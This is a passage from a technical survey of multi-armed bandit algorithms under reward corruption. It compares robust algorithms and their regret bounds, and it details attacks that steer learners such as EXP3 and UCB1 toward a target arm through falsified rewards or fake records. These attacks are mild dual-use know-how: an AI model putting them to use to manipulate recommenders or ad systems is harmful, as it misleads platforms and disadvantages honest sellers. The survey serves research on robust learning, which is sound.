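Under attack, the allowance prevents far more regret than it adds. Suppose the width uses C = 300 and the adversary uses all of that to set A's first 333 rewards to 0. AAE keeps both arms, A's average recovers, and AAE drops B after about 3,580 plays of each arm. The regret is about 1,430, compared with 399,900 for ordinary AAE.

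The user has to choose C in advance, though, and the allowance adds regret even if nobody tampers with the rewards. Choosing a C that is slightly too low does not necessarily make AAE fail. With an allowance of 100, an adversary who falsifies both arms needs a corruption level of about 520 to make AAE drop A. Above that level, the regret jumps to about 400,000, as it does without the allowance.

The allowance lengthens the test of every inferior arm and so adds order C to the regret for each of them, which means the added regret grows with the number of arms. Gupta and colleagues show that a learner who knows C can avoid this growth by lengthening each testing phase with extra plays of the arm that currently looks best. The corruption then adds only order C to the regret in total.

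### A slow copy that sees few false rewards

Lykouris and colleagues next removed the cost of the allowance when rewards are honest. Their method runs two copies of AAE, each with its own averages and play counts:

1. With probability 1 − 1/C, let the fast copy choose the arm. It uses ordinary confidence widths.
2. Otherwise, let the slow copy choose. Its widths are slightly larger.
3. If the slow copy drops an arm, drop that arm from the fast copy too.
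4. If the fast copy has no arms left, play any arm that the slow copy still has.

A weak adversary can't tell which copy is about to play, so each false reward reaches the slow copy with probability 1/C. If the total corruption is C, the slow copy receives about 1 of it on average. Lykouris and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the slow copy receives a corruption of at most ln(1/δ) + 3 while it is still testing arms. For δ = 0.01 this is about 7.6, however large C is. The slow copy therefore needs an allowance of order log T instead of C.

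In the two-arm example with C = 300 and uncorrupted rewards, the fast copy drops B after 530 plays and the slow copy after 904. The regret is about 570, roughly half the regret with the wider intervals, and it does not keep growing if the user chooses a larger C.

The method does much worse under attack. An adversary can make the fast copy drop A after 85 plays of each arm, at a corruption level of about 120. The slow copy needs about 1,810 of its own rounds to drop B. It gets only one round in 300, so this takes about 542,000 rounds, and the fast copy plays B in the meantime. The regret is about 217,000, compared with 1,430 for the wider intervals. The method is more useful over longer horizons. In a run of a billion rounds, the same attack would cause a regret of about 290,000, less than a thousandth of AAE's.

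The bound under corruption is of order KC log²T/Δ, summed over the inferior arms. The factor C comes from how rarely the slow copy plays. The factor K arises because the slow copy must divide its few rounds among all the arms, while the fast copy may have only one inferior arm left and play it every time.

### Layers for an unknown corruption level

The two-copy method still requires C as an input. Lykouris and colleagues remove this requirement by running about log T copies, which they call layers. The learner picks layer 1 about half the time, layer 2 a quarter, layer 3 an eighth, and so on. When a layer drops an arm, all the faster layers drop it too. If the chosen layer has no arms left, the learner plays an arm from the fastest layer that still has one.

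The learner picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so every layer for which 2^ℓ is at least C meets only a constant amount of corruption on average. The learner doesn't know which layers these are, but it doesn't have to, because the first of them to finish its tests will overrule any faster layer that made a mistake. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order

sum over inferior arms of (KC log(KT/δ) + log T) × log(KT/δ) / Δ

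In each arm's term of the regret bound, C can be replaced by the larger of that arm's corruption and the best arm's, so corrupting a third arm does not increase the term. Without corruption, the bound is of order log²T/Δ per inferior arm, a factor of log T more than for AAE, because each layer must test the arms separately.

This repeated testing adds a lot of regret in the two-arm example. Nine layers drop B within a million rounds, each after playing it about 805 times, and the remaining layers play B about 980 times in total. The regret on honest rewards is about 3,300, slightly more than EXP3's bound of 3,100. Over longer runs, the layers compare better with EXP3. At a hundred million rounds, their regret is about 6,400, while EXP3's bound is 31,000.

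Suppose an adversary falsifies the rewards of whichever arm layer 1 is due to play next. Layer 1 drops A after 176 plays of each arm, at a corruption level of about 490. Layer 2 receives too few of the false rewards to be misled. It drops B at about round 8,500, and from then on layer 1 can't play B either. Total regret is about 4,800, only 1,500 more than with uncorrupted rewards. To mislead layer 2 as well, the adversary would need about twice as much corruption, and layer 3 would take about twice as long to correct the error.

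The theorem's bound is much more pessimistic than this calculation. At a corruption level of 490, it exceeds 400,000 even without the constants, so it guarantees nothing over a million rounds.

### Restarting AAE

All of these methods keep AAE's permanent eliminations and add safeguards against wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues instead make eliminations temporary by restarting AAE at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, discarding all earlier rewards each time. If the adversary corrupts only the first C rounds, the regret is of order C plus AAE's usual regret, up to logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't need to know C.

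The attack that zeroes A's rewards during the first 634 rounds has no lasting effect on this algorithm. None of the early runs lasts long enough to drop either arm, and the run that starts at round 1,024 receives only uncorrupted rewards. That run and the nine after it each play B 496 times before dropping it. The total regret is about 2,200 with or without the attack, compared with 399,900 for AAE.

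Restarted AAE uses the same confidence widths and elimination test as ordinary AAE, so the whole improvement comes from limiting how long an elimination lasts. But restarting protects only against early corruption. An adversary who waits until the last restart, at round 524,288, can again use 317 false rewards to make AAE eliminate A, and the regret is then about 190,000.

### BARBAR: every arm gets another chance

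BARBAR, the main algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, handles corruption at any time. The name stands for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in epochs and never eliminates an arm:

1. Start with an estimated gap of 1 for every arm.
2. For each arm, plan λ/(estimated gap)² plays. The epoch lasts as many rounds as the planned plays add up to.
3. In each round, draw an arm at random with probability proportional to its planned plays.
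4. At the end of the epoch, estimate each arm's average by dividing its total reward by its planned plays.
5. Subtract a small margin from each average, equal to 1/16 of the arm's previous estimated gap, and take the highest result as the reference.
6. Set each arm's new estimated gap to the reference minus the arm's average, or to 2^(−m) if that is larger, where m is the number of the epoch. Discard the rewards and start the next epoch.

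The algorithm plays an arm fewer times if it looks poor, but always at least λ times per epoch. If corrupted rewards made the arm look poor, uncorrupted rewards in the next epoch can correct the estimate.

The proof shows why the damage stays in proportion to the corruption. A corruption of C_m in an epoch of N_m rounds moves each arm's average by at most 2C_m/N_m, apart from random error, because the adversary can't choose when the learner samples the arm. False rewards affect the next epoch directly and later epochs indirectly, because the margin in step 5 depends on the previous estimate. In the proof, the indirect effect shrinks by a factor of 8 with each epoch, while the maximum number of plays per arm grows by a factor of 4. The possible damage therefore halves with each epoch, and the total for each arm is at most of order C.

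With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order

KC + sum over inferior arms of (log T / Δ) × log((K/δ) log T)

BARBAR's guarantee no longer multiplies the corruption C by 1/Δ, as the layered race's did, which matters most when the gaps are tiny. For gaps of about √(K/T), BARBAR keeps nearly the same guarantee as on uncorrupted rewards until C reaches about √(T/K), which is 707 for two arms and a million rounds. The layered race's guarantee gets worse with any substantial corruption.

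### The factor K and the constants in BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues give an example in which BARBAR actually loses about K times C. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. After several uncorrupted epochs, BARBAR plays the good arm nearly all the time. The adversary then sets that arm's reward to 0 for one whole epoch, so C is the length of that epoch. All the arms now look equally good, so BARBAR plays each one the largest possible number of times in the next epoch, which is of order C plays for each of the K − 1 bad arms. This makes the next epoch about K times as long as it would otherwise have been.

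They also show that a learner can avoid the factor K if it is given extra information, such as the corruption level, the smallest gap or the mean of the best arm. They leave open whether an algorithm could avoid the factor without that information.

In a run of a million rounds, BARBAR's constants matter more than the factor K. The proof uses λ = 1024 ln((8K/δ) log₂T), which is about 10,600 in the two-arm example with δ = 0.01. Both arms start with an estimated gap of 1, so the first epoch lasts about 21,000 rounds, and BARBAR plays B in half of them. Those plays alone add about 4,200 to the regret, more than EXP3's bound for the whole run.

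The later epochs add even more regret. BARBAR plays B about 193,000 times in the million rounds, for a regret of about 77,000 on honest rewards. Each further fourfold increase in the horizon adds about 26,500 to that regret and doubles EXP3's bound, so BARBAR's regret falls below the bound only after several billion rounds. A smaller λ would reduce the regret, but the proof would no longer apply.

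The long first epoch makes the early attack harmless. Zeroing A's rewards for 634 rounds lowers A's average over the epoch by only 0.027, too little to change the plan for the second epoch. To make A look no better than B, the adversary would need a corruption level of about 4,200, even if it lowered A's reward and raised B's in the same rounds so that the two changes counted as one.

### Fixed epoch lengths

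Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, remove the factor K by fixing the length of each epoch in advance. The adversary can therefore no longer lengthen an epoch by making all the arms look alike. Their algorithm, BARBAT, sets the number of plays for each apparently inferior arm as BARBAR does and gives the remaining rounds to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch.

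This puts more trust in the apparent best arm, which may be the wrong one. To keep that risk small, BARBAT tolerates a smaller probability of error in each successive epoch. As a result, it also doesn't need to know the horizon. Its expected regret is of order

C + sum over inferior arms of log T × log(KT) / Δ

plus a term of order K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ)/Δ that does not depend on T. The corruption term matches the limit of order C that binds every algorithm when regret counts true rewards.

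BARBAT's constants are smaller than BARBAR's but still large. Its first epoch lasts about 5,600 rounds in the two-arm example. Its regret on honest rewards over the whole run is about 32,000, ten times EXP3's bound.

Hu and Chen present BARBAT as answering the question Gupta and colleagues left open. However, *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) credits Xu and Li's CBARBAR algorithm with a bound of the same order. Both algorithms still have regret of order log²T on honest rewards, a logarithmic factor more than necessary.

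### Tsallis-INF: an adversarial algorithm that learns faster

Zimmert and Seldin avoid that extra factor by building on methods for adversarial rewards. Their algorithm, Tsallis-INF, defines the loss in a round as 1 minus the reward and estimates each arm's total loss by importance weighting, as EXP3 does for rewards. It then picks the probabilities of playing each arm that minimise the expected estimated loss plus a penalty, called a regulariser, for concentrating on too few arms.

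The choice of regulariser determines how quickly the algorithm abandons an arm that looks poor. EXP3's exponential weights come from a regulariser based on Shannon entropy, the sum of p ln p over the arms. Tsallis-INF uses one based on the sum of √p, a form of Tsallis entropy. In round t this gives arm i the probability

p_i = t / (estimated total loss of i − x)²

where the number x makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no formula for x, but Newton's method finds it in a few steps.

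When the rewards are uncorrupted and arm B's mean reward is Δ below arm A's, B's estimated loss exceeds A's by about Δt after t rounds. The algorithm therefore plays B with probability about t/(Δt)², or 1/(Δ²t). Summing over T rounds gives about ln T/Δ² plays of B, the order that Lai and Robbins showed to be necessary. The algorithm achieves this exploration rate without estimating the gap or adding extra random plays. Zimmert and Seldin show that other forms of Tsallis entropy need a regulariser tuned to the unknown gaps to achieve it.

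### How one proof covers honest and corrupted rewards

The proof of the regret bound does not track confidence intervals. It compares two statements about the regret R and the expected number of plays of B, which we can call N. Ito gives a short general version of the argument. With two arms and slightly simplified terms, it goes like this:

1. The adversarial analysis shows that R is at most √(aN), where a is of order log T. Regret is therefore small if the algorithm rarely plays B.
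2. With honest rewards, R equals ΔN. Combining the two gives ΔN ≤ √(aN), so N is at most a/Δ² and R is at most a/Δ.
3. Corruption can make plays of B look less costly, but only by 2C in total. So R is at least ΔN − 2C.
4. Combining steps 1 and 3 now limits √N to at most √a/Δ + √(2C/Δ). Putting this back into step 1 gives R ≤ a/Δ + √(2aC/Δ).

Zimmert and Seldin call this the self-bounding property, because the regret limits how often the algorithm can have played B. The argument works for any pattern of corruption, early or late, and the algorithm doesn't need to know C or T.

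For K arms, the regret is of order

S log T + √(C × S log T), where S is the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms

This bound measures regret on corrupted rewards. Converting it to regret on true rewards adds at most 2C, so the corruption term is then of order C. Ito points out that the bound on corrupted rewards is stronger, because it implies a bound of order C + S log T on true rewards but does not follow from one.

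Ito's lower bound from the previous section matches the √C term up to a logarithmic factor. Ito conjectures that the lower bound is loose by this factor, at least for algorithms that do well on every uncorrupted problem.

*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) reduces the log T in the corruption term of the upper bound to roughly log(KT/(CS)), as Ito quotes the result. In the two-arm example with a corruption level of 10,000, the logarithm falls from 13.8 to about 4.

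### Tsallis-INF in the two-arm example

The constants in Zimmert and Seldin's theorem are small enough to be useful at a million rounds, unlike those in BARBAR's bound. For uncorrupted rewards, the theorem gives an upper bound of about 235 on the expected regret, close to the 198 estimated for AAE. For arbitrary rewards, the bound is about 5,700, nearly twice EXP3's.

| Corruption level | Tsallis-INF, at most, on corrupted rewards | Tsallis-INF, at most, on true rewards | EXP3, at most, on true rewards |
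|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 235 | 235 | 3,100 |
| 112 | about 460 | about 680 | about 3,300 |
| 1,000 | about 1,230 | about 3,230 | 5,100 |
| 10,000 | about 3,760 | about 23,800 | 23,100 |

Tsallis-INF therefore has the better guarantee when corruption is small, and at a level of 10,000 there is little difference.

The attack that zeroes A's rewards for 634 rounds lowers Tsallis-INF's probability of playing A to about 0.5%, compared with 46% for EXP3. But B's lead in the estimates is 317, the same as for EXP3, and A needs about 793 uncorrupted rounds on average to catch up. Tsallis-INF then shifts back to A quickly. The total regret is roughly 600, most of it from the attack and the recovery. The recovery time can vary widely between runs because the algorithm plays A only a few times while B leads.

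Zimmert and Seldin also compared the algorithms in simulations. When uncorrupted losses averaged close to 0.5, a version of Tsallis-INF with less noisy loss estimates did much better than UCB1 and EXP3 and only slightly worse than Thompson sampling. They also tested rewards whose means shifted over time while the gaps between arms stayed fixed. In those tests, the regret of UCB1 and Thompson sampling grew almost in proportion to T, while the regret of Tsallis-INF grew only logarithmically.

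Zimmert and Seldin's proof requires a single best arm, although Ito reports that similar bounds hold when several arms are tied for best. Zimmert and Seldin's guarantee also covers only the average over many runs, whereas the layered race and BARBAR have weaker bounds that hold with high probability in a single run.

### Cheaper computation and the current best bounds

Supporters of the elimination approach object to the computation that Tsallis-INF needs. Liu and colleagues point out that it has to solve an optimisation problem in every round, to a precision that grows with the horizon. For an ordinary bandit problem this means finding the single number x, so the objection is not very serious. Hu and Chen note that it is more serious when the learner chooses several arms at once. They also argue that algorithms like Tsallis-INF are hard to adapt to learners that work in parallel or update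 only in batches, whereas BARBAT extends to both.

Liu and colleagues instead analyse SAMBA, an algorithm that Walton and Denisov designed for uncorrupted rewards. SAMBA stores only one probability per arm, and the arm with the highest probability is the leader. If it plays another arm and receives a reward x, it multiplies that arm's probability by 1 + αx, where α is a fixed step size. If it plays the leader and receives a reward, it slightly lowers the probabilities of all the other arms. The leader gets the remaining probability.

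SAMBA stores no averages, so a false reward affects it only by shifting the current probabilities. Liu and colleagues show that a corruption of size c wears off after a number of rounds proportional to c. The regret on true rewards is of order

K log T / Δ + C / Δ

They describe this as asymptotically optimal, but that holds only if the gap stays fixed. With a gap of 0.01, C/Δ is a hundred times C. SAMBA also needs some advance knowledge of the gap, because α must be smaller than Δ divided by the mean of the second-best arm. This limit on α is 0.8 in the two-arm example, but only about 0.011 if the arms give rewards with probabilities 0.9 and 0.89.

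For the basic problem, the best bounds on expected regret with true rewards are therefore of order C + S log T. Hu and Chen credit this bound to Tsallis-INF and to a 2024 algorithm by Jin and colleagues that does not require a unique best arm. Recent work has moved on to harder problems. For example, *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) studies extreme noise and context-dependent rewards, and *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) addresses corrupted constraints.

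In the table, S is again the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms. The bounds are for regret on true rewards and omit constants. The last column uses the constants from each proof and assumes C = 300 for the two methods that need C.

| Algorithm | Order of the regret bound | Must the user know C? | Regret on honest rewards in the two-arm example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | none under corruption | – | about 198 |
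| AAE with wider intervals | S log T + KC | yes | about 1,060 |
| Fast and slow copies | KCS log²T | yes | about 570 |
| Layered race | KCS log²T | no | about 3,300 |
| Restarted AAE | C + S, up to logarithmic factors, for early corruption only | no | about 2,200 |
| BARBAR | KC + S log²T | no | about 77,000 |
| BARBAT | C + S log²T | no | about 32,000 |
| EXP3 | C + √(TK log K) | no | about 1,700 |
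| Tsallis-INF | C + S log T | no | at most 235 |
| SAMBA | (C + K log T)/Δ | no, but α depends on the gap | about 140 plus an unspecified constant, for α = 0.5 |

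## What changes when the attacker sees the chosen arm or adds fake records, 2023 to 2026

The randomised algorithms in the previous section rely on the adversary acting before the learner draws its arm, but many real attackers can act afterwards. A bot that triggers an ad and then decides whether to click has already seen which ad the site chose, so it is a strong adversary on its own visits. Someone who posts fake reviews, by contrast, can't change genuine reviews but can add reviews of any product at any time.

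### A regret guarantee that works for the attacker

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, showed that a strong attacker can make any low-regret algorithm, including EXP3, choose a target arm in all but o(T) of the T rounds. The total change to the rewards the learner receives grows more slowly than T, and the false rewards stay between 0 and 1. The attacker doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses, only that the algorithm's regret is of order T^α for some α below 1.

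The paper works with losses, but the attack is easy to restate for rewards. In the simpler case, the target arm pays at least some fixed amount ρ in every round. The attacker leaves the target's rewards alone and changes the reward of any other arm to 0 whenever the learner plays it. The proof takes four steps:

1. The learner sees one reward per round. It can't tell this attack from a game in which every arm except the target pays 0 in all rounds.
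2. An adversarial regret guarantee holds for any table of rewards, so it holds for this false one. In the false table the target is the best arm, and each play of another arm adds at least ρ to the regret.
3. If the guarantee limits the regret to M × T^α, the learner can play the other arms at most M × T^α / ρ times on average.
4. The attacker changes rewards only in those rounds, and by at most 1 each time, so the same limit applies to the attack cost.

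For EXP3, α is 1/2 and the cost is therefore of order √T.

In the two-arm example, B is the target. Its reward is 0 half the time, so it doesn't meet the condition in every round, but the argument also works with its average reward of 0.5. EXP3's regret bound of 3,100 then allows at most about 6,200 plays of A. Based on average values, EXP3 plays A an estimated 3,500 times, and the total change is about 3,200. It plays B in the other 996,500 rounds, for a regret of about 399,000.

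A weak adversary would need far more corruption for the same result, about 900,000, because it can't tell when EXP3 will play A and would have to set A's reward to 0 in all million rounds. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast in general terms in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. Both adversaries present the learner with the same false table, but the strong one has to falsify only the entries that the learner looks at.

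EXP3's guarantee on true rewards, 3,100 plus C, still holds under this attack, but it is useless because C is about 900,000. The attacker changed the observed rewards by only 3,200, but C counts every entry where the false table differs from the true one, including all the rewards of A that EXP3 never saw.

### Why UCB1 is still the easier target

In the two-arm example, the same attack costs about 98 against UCB1, a thirtieth of its cost against EXP3. The difference grows with the horizon because the cost grows with log T for UCB1 and with √T for EXP3. At a billion rounds, the attack costs about 150 against UCB1 and about 100,000 against EXP3.

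Both figures follow from how much each algorithm explores. An algorithm with lower regret plays arms that look worse less often, so the attacker has fewer rewards to falsify. Ma and Zhou point out that their attack needs less corruption and becomes more effective as the learner's regret rate improves. Wang and colleagues, adapting earlier work on attacks, state that if an algorithm has regret R on honest rewards, an attack with total corruption of order R can raise its regret to order T. EXP3's extra exploration therefore forces the attacker to use more corruption but doesn't make the algorithm safe.

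Before Ma and Zhou's paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) showed how to attack any low-regret algorithm that receives some information about each visitor before choosing an arm. The attacker replaces the rewards of all non-target arms with random noise independent of the arm and the visitor. This makes the target arm look best for everyone, provided that its true average reward is positive for every kind of visitor. The total corruption is again o(T) against any low-regret algorithm, and against LinUCB, a version of UCB for this setting, it grows only as a power of log T.

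Garcelon and colleagues add that this attack is hard to detect without prior knowledge, because the false rewards come from one fixed distribution, as the learner assumes real rewards do. A learner that already has data on each arm could compare old averages with new ones. In some applications, very low rewards would look suspicious even without earlier data, but in advertising they would look normal because most people don't click.

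### When the target arm pays almost nothing

If the target often pays 0, setting the other arms' rewards to 0 no longer puts it clearly ahead. Ma and Zhou's general attack therefore also raises the target's reward to a small minimum, f, whenever it would have been lower. This involves two costs that pull in opposite directions:

- The learner plays the target almost all the time, so raising its reward costs up to fT.
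- Each play of another arm now adds at least f to the regret on the false table, so EXP3 may play the other arms up to about √T / f times, and the attacker has to falsify each of those rewards.

A larger f raises the first cost and lowers the second. They are equal when f is T^(−1/4), which makes the total cost of order T^(3/4). The published attack shrinks the minimum over time, to t^(−1/4) in round t. For an algorithm with regret of order T^α, the same calculation gives a cost of order T^((1+α)/2). Over a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, while √T is 1,000.

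Ma and Zhou also prove a lower bound for attackers who don't know the learner's algorithm. An attack that works against every algorithm with regret of order T^α must, on some problem, change the rewards by a total of at least order T^α. Their proof uses a version of EXP3 with a small step size η, of order T^(−α). EXP3 starts with equal probabilities, so if a non-target arm always gives the maximum reward, EXP3 would play it at least T/K times on average without an attack. Lowering the arm's observed rewards by a total of one unit reduces that average by at most ηT. To bring it close to zero, the attacker has to lower the rewards by about 1/(ηK) in total, which is of order T^α.

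This lower bound matches the total corruption used by the simpler attack. A gap remains for target arms with almost no reward, where the best known attack on EXP3 uses total corruption of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound is only order √T. Ma and Zhou leave open which is closer to the true minimum.

### Experiments with EXP3 and a hardened version

Ma and Zhou tested their attacks on two arms, averaging over 10 runs of up to a million rounds. The better arm's reward was fixed at 1, and the target arm's at either 0.5 or 0. They attacked EXP3 and ExpRb, a variant that Yang and colleagues designed in 2020 to withstand corruption up to a budget Φ fixed in advance. ExpRb's regret is of order √(K log K × T) + KΦ log T. The table gives the results for a million rounds.

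| Learner | Plays of the target when it pays 0.5 | Attack cost | Plays of the target when it pays 0 | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3, no attack | 1.5% | – | 0.8% | – |
| EXP3 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb, Φ = 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb, Φ = 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb, Φ = 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

The attack on EXP3 worked better over longer horizons, as the theory predicts. When the target arm's reward was 0.5, EXP3 chose that arm 81.5% of the time in a run of a thousand rounds and 98.5% of the time in a run of a million.

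The ExpRb results don't contradict the algorithm's guarantee, because in all six settings the attack exceeded the budget ExpRb was built to withstand. Ma and Zhou acknowledge this mismatch. Their attack has no fixed budget and uses as much corruption as the learner's choices require. The two larger settings of Φ also leave ExpRb with little or no guarantee over a million rounds. For Φ = 251,000, the term KΦ log T is about seven million, and an algorithm set to tolerate that much corruption learns very slowly even without an attack.

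Robust algorithms may also fail to stop an attacker who wants to promote an arm, because a regret guarantee limits how much reward the learner loses, and favouring the target may lose very little. Ma and Zhou describe two products with the same click rate. If one seller tricks the site into always showing its product, the site has no regret, though the other seller has reason to complain. Or suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.001 and the other always gives 0. A learner that plays only the second arm for a million rounds has a regret of 1,000, which is well within EXP3's bound.

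### How a strong adversary exploits importance weighting

EXP3 recovered from early corruption in the two-arm example because it divides each reward by the probability of the play, so its rare plays of A counted heavily. A strong adversary can wait for those plays. In the second half of the attack described above, EXP3 plays A only about 225 times in 500,000 rounds. By changing those rewards to 0, with a total corruption of about 200, the attacker removes all the evidence that would have led EXP3 to return to A.

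The attacker can also use the division to make a poor arm look good. Suppose that after 100,000 uncorrupted rounds, A leads B by 40,000 in estimated reward and EXP3 plays B only once in 2,200 rounds. If the attacker waits for a play of B that pays 0 and changes the reward to 1, B's estimated total rises by 2,200. This erases the lead A gains over B in about 5,600 uncorrupted rounds.

A weak adversary doesn't have this advantage. It must set B's reward to 1 before the draw, when EXP3 has only a 1 in 2,200 chance of playing B and producing the large estimate. The change therefore adds 1 to B's estimated reward on average, as it would if EXP3 observed every arm.

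If B's reward always appears to be 1, A's lead shrinks by 0.1 a round, so halving it from 40,000 to 20,000 takes about 200,000 rounds. B's reward would have been 1 in half of those rounds anyway, so a weak adversary needs a corruption level of about 100,000. EXP3 plays B only about 90 times in those rounds, and a strong adversary needs to change only about half of those rewards, or 45.

Di and Gu (2026) study this amplification in a more general problem in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. Each option is a vector of d numbers, and in each round an adversary picks a second vector that determines the rewards of all the options. A strong adversary then sees the chosen option and its reward, and may change the reward the learner observes, by at most C in total. The learner knows C, and regret is calculated from the unchanged rewards.

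Di and Gu give two reasons why an algorithm built for adversarial rewards doesn't cover these false rewards. First, the attacker's change depends on which arm the learner chose, so no reward vector fixed before that choice could have produced it. Second, the algorithm's guarantee would apply to the observed rewards, but the goal is to do well on the true ones.

Their algorithm, CRW-FTRL, replaces inverse probabilities with a number for each option called its radius. It computes the radii together with the playing probabilities and never lets a radius shrink during the run. An option's radius determines how strongly a false reward can move its estimate, so an attacker who waits for a rarely played option no longer multiplies the damage by the inverse of its probability. Unlike EXP3's estimates, the new ones can be wrong on average. An extra term in the regulariser, the penalty that keeps the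 probabilities spread out, offsets both this error and the estimates' random variation.

With high probability, the regret with K options is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best known rate without corruption, and the second matches a lower bound. For general sets of options, CRW-FTRL improves the part of the bound that doesn't depend on C from √(d³T) to d√T. Di and Gu credit the earlier rate to a 2024 algorithm by Liu and others. The improvement is so far theoretical, because it requires running CRW-FTRL on a number of options that grows exponentially with d.

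Ordinary bandits are the special case in which the arms share no structure and d is about K. The bound then has roughly the same form as ExpRb's, so the improvement is for linear problems, where d can be much smaller than the number of arms.

### Defences when the attack budget is known

Wang and colleagues (2025) return to arms with fixed honest distributions and study how well a learner can do against a strong adversary. C is now the total change to the rewards the learner observes.

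Several of the earlier repairs fail when the attacker can see the chosen arm. One of them runs a fast and a slow copy of AAE. A weak adversary couldn't target the slow copy because it didn't know which copy would choose next. But once the fast copy has dropped arm A, only the slow copy can still play it, so an attacker who sees A played knows that the slow copy chose it. BARBAR has a similar weakness, because its proof assumes that an adversary can't restrict its corruption of an arm's rewards to the rounds when the learner plays that arm.

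AAE with wider confidence intervals still works against this attacker because it does not rely on chance. Its extra width of C/n covers any set of changes that add up to C, no matter when the adversary chooses them. Wang and colleagues prove a regret of order S log T + KC, where S is again the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms. The earlier figures for this method in the two-arm example still apply.

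No algorithm can avoid the KC term. Suppose one of K arms always gives a small reward ε and the rest give 0. Whenever the learner plays the good arm, the attacker changes its reward to 0, which uses ε of the corruption budget C. The attacker can therefore hide the arm for C/ε plays. After (K/2) × (C/ε) rounds, at least half the arms have been played no more than C/ε times each. If the good arm is among them, the learner has seen only zeros and has lost ε in all but at most C/ε of those rounds, so its regret is of order KC. With ten arms and a C of 100, the proof gives a regret of about 400.

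Against a weak adversary, the unavoidable loss is only of order C. A strong adversary can force a larger loss because it falsifies the good arm's reward only when the learner plays that arm, while a weak one has to do so in every round of the deception. If the learner spreads its plays evenly over K arms, it plays the good arm in one round in K, so the same budget lasts the strong adversary K times as long.

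### Defences when the attack budget is unknown

Not knowing C matters much more against a strong adversary. Tsallis-INF has regret of order C + S log T against a weak adversary without knowing C. No algorithm that doesn't know C can match this against a strong adversary, or even guarantee regret bounded by a power of log T plus a power of C.

This follows from the rule quoted earlier, that an attack whose size is of order R can cause linear regret in an algorithm whose regret without an attack is R. If R were a power of log T, an attack of that size would raise the regret to order T. But C would then be so small that the supposed guarantee would still bound the regret by a power of log T, which is a contradiction. By the same reasoning, if a guarantee has the form T^a + C^b, then b must be at least 1/a. If an algorithm's regret without an attack is √T, its guarantee must therefore include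 a term of at least order C².

Wang and colleagues come close to this limit with an elimination algorithm that runs in phases, each twice as long as the one before. The confidence width includes an allowance for corruption, which starts high and later halves with each phase. In the two-arm example, the allowance is 707 for the first nine phases, then 512, 256 and so on, down to 1 in the last phase, which covers nearly half the run.

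Eventually the allowance falls below the true C, and the attacker may be able to make the algorithm drop the best arm. By then the phases are long, with roughly T/C plays of each arm, so a total change of C can shift an average by only about C²/T. An arm that survives in place of the best one must be nearly as good. A loss of C²/T per round over T rounds adds up to C². The full bound, leaving out logarithmic factors, is of order

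√(KT) + KC²

This bound weakens quickly as C grows. With C = 98, which is enough to make UCB1 fail in the two-arm example, the two terms add up to about 20,600, ignoring constant factors. At C = 707, the second term alone reaches a million, so the bound guarantees nothing.

| | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Extra regret when the learner knows C | order C | order KC |
| Best known regret of this kind when it doesn't | C + S log T | √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors |
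| Corruption at which that bound becomes useless | order T | order √T |

Another approach does better under larger attacks. The learner runs about log₂ T copies of an elimination algorithm, each assuming a different attack budget (2, 4, 8 and so on), and a second bandit algorithm learns which copy to follow. The regret is of order KC√T or √(KC) × T^(2/3), depending on the second algorithm. The second bound is lower than the C² bound once C exceeds about T^(4/9), or roughly 460 at a million rounds. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single method is best for every C, and a user who doesn't know C has no firm rule for choosing between them. In simulations where the attacker used Jun and colleagues' strategy until its budget ran out, Wang and colleagues' algorithms had lower regret than earlier ones in most cases.

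### Attackers who can only add records

Few attackers can see and rewrite every reward. On a restaurant review site, for example, anyone can open fake accounts and post ratings, but they can't change the ratings of real customers. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, model an attacker who can add fake records, each naming an arm and a reward within the valid range, such as a click or a rating from one to five stars. The learner treats these records as real, so each one changes an arm's average, its number of plays and the count of rounds. The paper defines attack cost as the number of fake records, but also tracks how far their rewards lie from the arms' true means.

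This attacker is more powerful in one respect than one who changes rewards, because it can add records about an arm the learner isn't playing. In the two-arm example, about 110 fake records in which A's reward is 0, all added before the first round, would keep UCB1 playing B for the whole run. An attacker who changes A's real rewards needs to change about the same number, but has to be ready to do so for almost the whole run. Each fake record lowers A's index by lowering A's average and narrowing A's confidence width.

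Once the learner has genuine records of an arm, the attacker has to outweigh them. If UCB1 has played A 100 times with an average of 0.9, 125 fake zeros bring the average down to 0.4. The number of fake records needed depends on how far the average has to fall and on the distance between the minimum reward and the target's mean. Zeng and colleagues prove that order log T fake records per non-target arm suffice against UCB if that distance is large enough. The learner then plays the target in T − o(T) rounds.

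The result also holds if the attacker can add only small batches of records with a waiting period between them, as it might to avoid detection. A more general version covers Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and any other algorithm that rarely plays an arm whose average reward has fallen behind. Genuine feedback that the learner did not request weakens the attack by diluting the fake records. If the amount of such feedback grows in proportion to T, the number of fake records the attacker needs may too.

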